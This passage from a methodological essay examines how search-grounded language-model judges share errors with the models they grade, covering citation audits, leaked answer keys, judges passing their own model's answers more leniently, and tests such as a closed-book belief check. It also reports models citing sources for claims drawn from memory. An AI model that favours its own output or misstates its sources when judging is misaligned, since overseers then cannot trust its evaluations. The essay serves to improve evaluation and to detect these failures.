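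The prompts for the two conditions also differed. With search, GPT-4o had to evaluate the claim "based on the snippets provided" and explain its reasoning, which may have encouraged it to give a verdict. The study can't separate this effect from the effect of the search results. It also provides little evidence about false beliefs stored in a model's weights, because the researchers had planted the central falsehoods.

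A larger experiment supports the finding that search makes models too willing to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%.

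The models did worst on underspecified questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the US state. They declined to answer 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge must also decide whether to abstain when a label is ambiguous. Models abstained more often when the retrieved text stated that the answer was unknown or the question was mistaken, but for many ambiguous items no such page will exist.

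### Whether cited pages support their claims

A model under evaluation that searches the web often attaches a citation to its answer. Audits of generative search, in which a model writes an answer from search results and cites them, suggest that the judge should open the cited page before treating the citation as evidence. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) cites two earlier audits of text-based systems. A 2023 audit found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements, and a 2025 audit of deep research agents found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system.

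In their own audit, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for claims supported by YouTube videos. Three model judges compared 11,943 claims with the transcript, title and description of the cited video. The most lenient judge found 3.7% of the claims unsupported, and the strictest, GPT-5.2, found 18.7%. This range suggests that the labels are ambiguous, because the judges had the same evidence and instructions and differed mainly in how much exaggeration they accepted. Two people who checked samples of the claims agreed with the judges on 80% to 95% of them.

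The figures are lower than those from the earlier audits, but they are hard to compare because the systems, tasks and definitions of support all differ. A claim based on something visible in a video but absent from its transcript would also count as unsupported.

Few of the unsupported claims contradicted the video. Most added a detail that the video did not contain, such as an exact percentage, or stated its message too strongly. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suspect that the added details come from the model's memory. If so, the model can attach a respectable citation to a false claim from memory, and a judge that sees only the citation will count the error as a sourced fact. The audit checked only whether the video supported each claim, so a claim that accurately repeated a video's false statement passed.

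Amani and colleagues found that a noticeable fraction of claims in chatbot answers came from search results that the answers did not cite. A judge that reads only the cited pages may therefore miss the source that the model under evaluation used.

### Choosing and tracing sources

The most direct safeguard is to trace each claim to its primary source. The judge follows a page's links and references until it reaches whoever produced the fact, such as the UN's population tables instead of a news story about them. For bixonimania, the judge would trace the *Cureus* paper back to the preprints and find no independent study behind them. Snippets rarely include references, so the judge has to open full pages. There seems to be no published test of how much tracing reduces false accepts.

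Tracing also lets the evaluator count original sources instead of pages. A program can group pages that share long passages or cite the same source, then give each group one vote. Druck and Smith suggest removing near-duplicates from search results but did not test this. A filter based on shared wording would probably miss many of the rewrites in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because each one blended several originals. Agreement between pages can also reflect real consensus, so the program must look for a common source, not just similar content.

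Filtering pages by date takes less work. If the judge ignores pages published after the subject answered, it can't read pages based on that answer. Ignoring pages published after the benchmark's release removes many copies of the answer key, though some exam questions were online before they entered a benchmark. A rule that pages must be at least a month old would have excluded Germain's hot-dog page. But date limits also exclude recent corrections.

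Excluding every machine-written page would remove about two fifths of the pages that ChatGPT cited. Detectors also perform poorly on text from new models and on machine-written text that people have edited. Once Druck and Smith accounted for quality and for whether the model itself had written the page, machine authorship had no effect on how often a page was cited.

Screening pages for accuracy may be more useful, and Yu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of its effect. They had GPT-5-nano write misleading articles that replaced true names and numbers with plausible false ones. When these articles made up two thirds of the available pages, they took 19% of the top ten places under BM25, a standard keyword-based ranking method. When GPT-5-nano ranked the pages instead, the misleading articles took less than 0.1% of those places.

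This impressive result may not carry over to shared errors. The ranking model may have identified the false articles because it had already learned the right names. If it had learned a wrong answer instead, it might rank an accurate page too low to reach the judge. An evaluator could check for this by having the model rank accurate pages on questions that it answers incorrectly without search.

Blocking dataset-hosting sites does not keep out all leaked answer keys, because exam-preparation sites and forums also post the answers. Wang and colleagues used a language model to detect retrieved text that revealed a question's answer. On one benchmark, the model found 83% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. An evaluator could remove the flagged pages before the judge reads them. Wang and colleagues also recommend confining agents to a fixed collection of documents,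 which prevents leaks if the collection contains no answer keys.

Giving the judge a different search engine from the subject's should reduce the chance that both read the same page. Amani and colleagues found that each chatbot's search engine favours certain websites, and the MedQA results confirm that the choice of source can greatly change exposure. Neither study measured the effect on shared errors. The evaluator must also check who supplies the results, since Serper, for example, returns Google's. Changing engines can also make the judge worse, as it did when SAGE used Tavily.

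Saving the pages lets the evaluator trace errors to their source, though it doesn't prevent them. Yao and colleagues could separate irrelevant results from bad reasoning only because they had the search results that GPT-4o saw. The evaluator should also save everything the subject's search returned, including pages the subject did not cite. The evaluator can then count how many of the judge's false accepts rest on a page that the subject had also retrieved, and how many rest on a different page with the same origin.

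## How to test whether the judge errs independently of the subject

Saved pages can reveal which source misled a judge, but not whether the judge would have made the subject's mistake anyway. The judge's accuracy and kappa don't reveal that either. The evaluator has to compare how the judge treats two groups of the subject's wrong answers: those it would have given itself and those it would not. If *b* is the judge's own answer from memory,

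excess = P(pass | subject wrong, answer matches b) − P(pass | subject wrong, answer differs from b)

An excess of zero means that the judge is no more likely to pass a wrong answer when it matches the judge's own, but the judge may still pass many wrong answers. Suppose a subject gives 400 wrong answers, of which 100 match the judge's own. A judge that passes 10% of each group makes 40 false accepts with an excess of zero. A judge that passes 12% of the matching answers and 2% of the others makes only 18 false accepts, but it favours subjects that share its mistakes.

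### Listing every model's roles

Before running any experiment, the evaluator should list every job that a language model did. A model may have written the questions or the answer key, labelled the data, answered the questions, written search queries, ranked or summarised pages, judged the answers, or checked a sample of the judgments. The evaluator should also record whether developers trained one model on another's output.

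Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, give such an account for a benchmark of 750 questions about hospital records. One type of question asks whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible verdicts are yes, no, too little data, and medically ambiguous. GPT-5.5 had three roles:

- It set the reference labels together with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
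- It was one of the 16 systems under evaluation and came first, with 76.1% of verdicts correct.
- It judged the quality of the systems' reports, including whether the cited evidence supported their claims.

The three labelling models agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183, and gave three different verdicts on the other 11, which went to clinicians. Chatrath and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5's vote was redundant on the 556 unanimous cases. Removing it would leave those labels unchanged, but all three models could still have made the same mistake in those cases.

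The split cases are a more immediate concern, because GPT-5.5's vote may have decided some of them. Clinicians reviewed 24 of these cases and agreed with the label on 18. At that rate, about 46 of the 183 labels are wrong, and GPT-5.5 finished only about four cases ahead of Claude Opus 5. But setting labels did not guarantee a high score, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also set them and scored 72.7%, behind several systems that did not. The labelling models had detailed decision rules that the evaluated systems never saw, so identical mistakes were less likely.

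The clinicians agreed with the label on all 46 unanimous cases in their sample, but they worked from the three models' reports instead of the patient records, and the team acknowledges that the review was not truly independent. Whenever the clinicians rejected a majority label, they chose the dissenting model's verdict. Perhaps one of the models was always right, or the reports limited what the clinicians considered. If all three models had overlooked a blood test, the clinicians would probably have missed it too. Even an independent review that found no errors in 46 cases would be compatible with an error rate of about 6%, or 35 of the 556 labels.

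A separate problem is that GPT-5.5, the judge, was also one of the systems evaluated. The five OpenAI systems scored between 0.961 and 0.971 on the share of claims supported by their cited evidence, and no other system scored above 0.940. The team notes that GPT-5.5 ranked only fourth of the five. That is some evidence against the judge preferring its own text, but not against it preferring text by OpenAI models in general. All five also ran in the same software, Codex, which could explain the gap by itself. A second judge from another developer would test directly for a preference for OpenAI models, but the team leaves that for future work.

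### Asking the judge for its own answer

The closed-book belief test measures the excess defined above:

1. Ask the judge model each question several times, without search and without the subject's answer. If it usually gives the same answer, record that answer as its belief.
2. Have people establish the correct answers without seeing the judge's beliefs or verdicts.
3. Run the search-grounded judge on the subject's answers as usual.
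4. Take the answers that people marked wrong and separate those that match the judge's belief from those that don't. A person or another model should do the matching.
5. Compare the shares that the judge passed.

In an invented example, the subject gives 400 wrong answers.

| Subject's wrong answers | Number | Passed by the judge | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the judge's belief | 100 | 18 | 18% |
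| Differ from it | 300 | 15 | 5% |

The excess is 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 21. If the judge had passed only 5% of the matching answers, it would have made 13 fewer false accepts.

This test is a proposal, not an established procedure. *Judging Against the Reference* used a closely related control, in which each judge's own answers served as the references.

Running the same judge without search shows how much search has helped. Suppose the closed-book judge passes 80 of the 100 matching answers (80%) and 60 of the other 300 (20%). Its excess is 60 percentage points, so search has removed nearly four fifths of it. If the closed-book excess were close to zero, search would have had little shared leniency to correct.

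The evaluator should ask for the judge's own belief in a separate call, because asking can change the verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges on answers that came with persuasive explanations. The judges rejected wrong answers 13% more often when told to answer the question themselves before ruling. The instruction may be useful, but an evaluator who added it only for this test would be measuring a different judge from the one in use.

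Asking the judge the same question several times can show that its answer is stable, but a stable answer may still be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 hospital cases, and each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 14% to 21% of the cases. If the judge gives a different answer every time or says that it doesn't know, the evaluator should put the item in a third group instead of forcing a match.

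An excess of false accepts may come from the judge's memory or from retrieved pages that repeat the same mistakes. To check, the evaluator can give the same questions and saved pages to a second judge whose memory does not contain those mistakes. If the second judge passes 16 of the 100 matching answers, the pages or the questions probably explain most of the excess. If it passes 5, the first judge's memory is the more likely cause.

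Calling the judge again with the saved pages and the question, but not the subject's answer, can help diagnose individual errors. For example, an evaluator could do this after the judge passes an answer that says India overtook China in population in 2022 instead of 2023.

| Judge's answer from memory | Judge's answer from the pages | Likely reason for the false accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | It fell back on memory or deferred to the subject |
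| 2022 | 2022 | The pages are wrong, or it misread them, perhaps because of its belief |
| 2023 | 2022 | The pages are wrong, or it misread them |
| 2023 | 2023 | The subject's answer or style swayed it |

A person then reads the pages to tell a false source from a misreading, because the belief test alone can miss shared misreadings. In the third row, the judge's belief is correct, so the test groups the item with answers that differ from that belief. Many such errors would raise the comparison group's pass rate and make the excess look smaller.

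Most of the effort goes into human labelling. If the subject is right 80% of the time, people must check about 2,000 answers to find 400 wrong ones. An evaluator can reduce this by first collecting the judge's own answers to the questions, then having people check a larger share of the subject's answers that match the judge's. The two pass rates remain valid if people check a random selection within each group, but choosing items by the judge's verdict would bias the rates unless the evaluator corrects for it.

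### Comparing judges on the same answer

The belief test needs no second judge, but it can't show whether another judge would have done better. A *crossed design* can show this by having several models answer the same questions and then each judge every answer. *Eval-Pair Matrix* gives a worked example for judges that read supplied passages.

The researchers started with questions that had passages and a human-written answer. For each question, a model picked one fact the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that stated it. For instance, it changed the rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US in Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35%. Of 300 altered records, 275 passed all the checks on the rewriting. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. Each then judged all three models' answers against the original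 passages, without seeing the altered text while judging.

A simple comparison would ask whether each judge catches fewer errors in its own model's answers than in other models' answers. But some models' answers are harder to judge. Grok refused to answer or reported insufficient evidence about 25% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT, and all three judges did worst on Grok's answers, as measured by F1. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same answer. For an answer *a* by model *g*, let *Y* be 1 if a judge flags an error and 0 if it doesn't:

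Δₐ = Y(judge g) − average of Y for the other two judges

If GPT and Gemini both miss an error in GPT's answer but Grok flags it, Δ is 0 − 0.5, or −0.5. A negative average Δ would mean that judges are more lenient towards their own model's answers.

On answers that had adopted the planted error, the average was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. The separate averages for the three models differed widely, at −3.8 for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, because the judges caught different shares of the planted errors.

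| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Gemini seems harsh on itself only because it catches more errors in every model's answers. Subtracting each judge's average from its row before the comparison leaves effects of about −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 points. An evaluator who looks at a single subject should make this adjustment, because otherwise a strict judge will appear biased against its own model.

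A second result, which is harder to dismiss, is that on answers that had avoided the planted error, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). A person reviewed 25 flags that had seemed to be false alarms because the answers avoided the planted error. None was clearly false, and 22 pointed to other, genuine errors. In one case, GPT had attributed a lease accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission when it came from another body, and Grok flagged the mistake.

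The researchers conclude that the gap arose because the labels covered only the planted error, while the judges were asked to flag any error. This explains why the flags looked false, but not why judges raised fewer of them against their own model. If most of the flags were justified, a judge that raised fewer may have missed real errors in its own model's answers. These errors arose naturally, so they are closer than the planted ones to the errors an evaluator worries about. However, the same person found no missed errors in 31 answers that, according to the labels, judges had correctly left unflagged, which counts against this reading. Most of the apparent false alarms also involved refusals or remarks about conflicting evidence, so the models may share a convention about such answers rather than a false belief. A better check would have people review the answers that the other judges flagged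 but the model's own judge did not.

The near-zero result for planted errors is weak evidence about shared beliefs, because the subjects took those errors from the altered passages and had not learned them in training. The judges also did not search for evidence, and GPT-5.4 had the additional role of deciding which answers had adopted the planted error. In the human review, 3 of 9 supposed misses by judges were not clear misses.

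Comparing judges cannot detect a mistake that they all make. If all three miss an error, Δ is 0 − 0, just as it would be if none of them favoured its own model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, and Δ would be zero on those items.

An evaluator could adapt the design to search-grounded judges by using wrong answers that the subjects gave to real questions. Each judge would grade every answer twice, once from saved pages shared by all the judges and once from its own search. If a judge were lenient towards its own model's answers only when it did its own search, the likely cause would be its queries or the pages it found. If it were lenient both times, the cause would more likely be its memory, its reading of the pages or its stylistic preferences.

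The judges should make different mistakes from each other, but model family is a poor guide to whether they do. Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges from the same family, or with the same prompt style, would have more strongly correlated errors. On the RewardBench pairs, prompt style made no measurable difference, and errors were, if anything, slightly less correlated within families than across them. An evaluator should therefore measure how often candidate judges err on the same items.

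### Having people check agreements

The human-checked sample has to include answers on which the two judges agree, even though most of these agreements will be correct. At least one judge must be wrong in every disagreement, but reviewing only disagreements would miss any wrong answer that both judges pass.

In an invented example, a judge passes 750 of a subject's 1,000 answers, and a second judge passes 700 of those 750. People check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements.

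| Answers passed by the first judge | Number | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge passes, answer matches first judge's belief | 600 | 100 | 3 | 18 |
| Second judge passes, answer differs from that belief | 100 | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| Second judge fails | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Checking only the disagreements would reveal 20 false accepts and miss an estimated 22. That estimate is rough, because 3 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with about 4 to 51 errors in the group of 600. The largest group has the lowest error rate, so it needs the largest sample. People should also check some answers that the judge rejected, to estimate its false rejects.

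Whether false accepts or false rejections are more common depends on the judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small models as judges, false accepts made up roughly 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best judges. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how models fail to recall facts, found the opposite with its own judge. For each language in the study, the researchers checked 25 answers that the judge had accepted and 25 that it had rejected. They agreed with 99% of the acceptances and 87% of the rejections, and 13 of the 14 verdicts they disagreed with were rejections of right answers.

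When a sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, the evaluator must weight the results by how often the judge gives each verdict. Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, and about 1% of the accepted answers and 87% of the rejected answers are wrong. The judge then accepts about 8 wrong answers and rejects 174, so it passes 4.4% of all wrong answers. Without the weights, the sample would give a false-accept rate of 1.1%.

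People also need to check apparent shared errors, because many turn out to be errors in the labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with Jev, one of the decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. From 990 items, the team selected the 108 on which only one judge contradicted the benchmark's label, the 55 on which both did, and 20 on which neither did. A team member labelled all 183 without seeing the benchmark's labels or the judges' verdicts. The table shows the final human decisions on the 55 items that both judges seemed to get wrong.

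| Benchmark | Items | Label confirmed | Judges right | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| HaluEval | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |

People confirmed only 9 of the 55 as errors by the judges. Correcting the labels made the most difference on HaluEval, which asks whether an answer is faithful to the evidence supplied. According to the original labels, Jev made 30 errors on 240 answers, and GPT-6 made 26 of the same errors. With the corrected labels, Jev made 10 errors and shared only 2 with GPT-6. An evaluator who trusted the original labels would have concluded that the two judges tend to fail on the same answers.

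The adjudication provides much less evidence about errors that the judges share with the benchmark's labels. People checked only 20 of the 827 items on which both judges agreed with the label. They confirmed 18 labels and could not decide the other 2. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, finding no clear error in 20 items is consistent with an error rate as high as about 14%. An evaluator with ambiguous labels should devote more of the human checking to this group, because nothing else will expose a mistake there.

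Li and colleagues had planned a second human pass but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. An author settled the 39 items on which Claude and the first annotator differed, but nobody reviewed mistakes that both made. The team warns that Claude may fail in the same ways as the judges, so its agreement with the annotator is not evidence of independence.

Adding more models does not solve this problem. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of three language models' ratings, the result repeated Jev's wrong answer on 82 of its 84 most confident errors. People labeling the items should work from the question and the answer, look for primary sources themselves, and be free to mark an item undecidable. They should not see the judge's explanation or search results until they have recorded a label.

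### What disagreement can prove without labels

Some checks require no human labels. If an answer is either right or wrong and two judges disagree about it, exactly one of them has made an error. Two judges that disagree on 30 of 100 answers must therefore have made at least 30 errors between them. They can't both be 90% accurate, because they would then have made only 20 errors in total.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) generalises this idea to any number of labels in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The evaluator sets a minimum accuracy for every judge on each label. A program then works out how many verdicts each judge could have got right for each possible mix of labels in the unknown answer key. If no mix would let all the judges meet the requirement, the program raises an alarm. In principle, it never raises a false alarm if each item has one correct label.

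The published example does not demonstrate this. GPT-4 and a panel of people each labeled 25 pairs of chat responses as first better, second better or tie. Corrada-Emmanuel claims that they can't both have been right more than half the time on every label. But if the panel had been right every time, GPT-4 would have been right on 3 of the 4 pairs where the first response was better, 10 of the 18 where the second was better, and all 3 ties. Both would then have been right more than half the time on every label, so those counts should not trigger an alarm.

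A correct alarm can't identify which judge is inaccurate. An evaluator can include the existing answer key as another judge, which may reveal that the key and the judges can't all be accurate, and the inaccurate one may be the key. The assumption that each item has a single correct label may also fail for an ambiguous item such as "India is larger than China".

Shared errors reduce disagreement between judges and so make an alarm less likely, which means the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the judges err independently. If two judges pass the same 30 wrong answers and agree about everything else, their verdicts match completely, as they would if both judges were perfect. An evaluator can use alarms to find a judge that is too inaccurate, but needs human labels to find shared errors.

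### What to disclose

Readers can assess a judge's independence only if the evaluator publishes more than one agreement figure. *Eval-Pair Matrix* recommends reporting results for every pairing of judge and subject, along with comparisons on the same answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pairing against correct labels. For a search-grounded judge, a full account would include:

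- the name, version and role of every model, including any that set labels, wrote queries or matched answers
- the prompts, search engine and search dates, the saved evidence, and how many pages the subject and the judge both retrieved
- the numbers of false accepts, false rejects and abstentions for each subject, with ambiguous items counted separately
- the pass rates from the closed-book belief test, with and without search, and the number of wrong answers in each group
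- how the evaluator chose the human-checked sample, how many agreements it included, and how the evaluator weighted the results
- who labelled the sample, what they could see, how often they agreed, and how many original labels they overturned
- the number of items that people could not decide, and how those items affect the score.

The last figure can be large enough to change a comparison. If a subject has 680 right answers out of 1,000 and people can't decide whether another 40 are right, its score lies between 68% and 72%. The evaluator should publish that range, because a single score would depend on how the judge ruled on those 40 answers.
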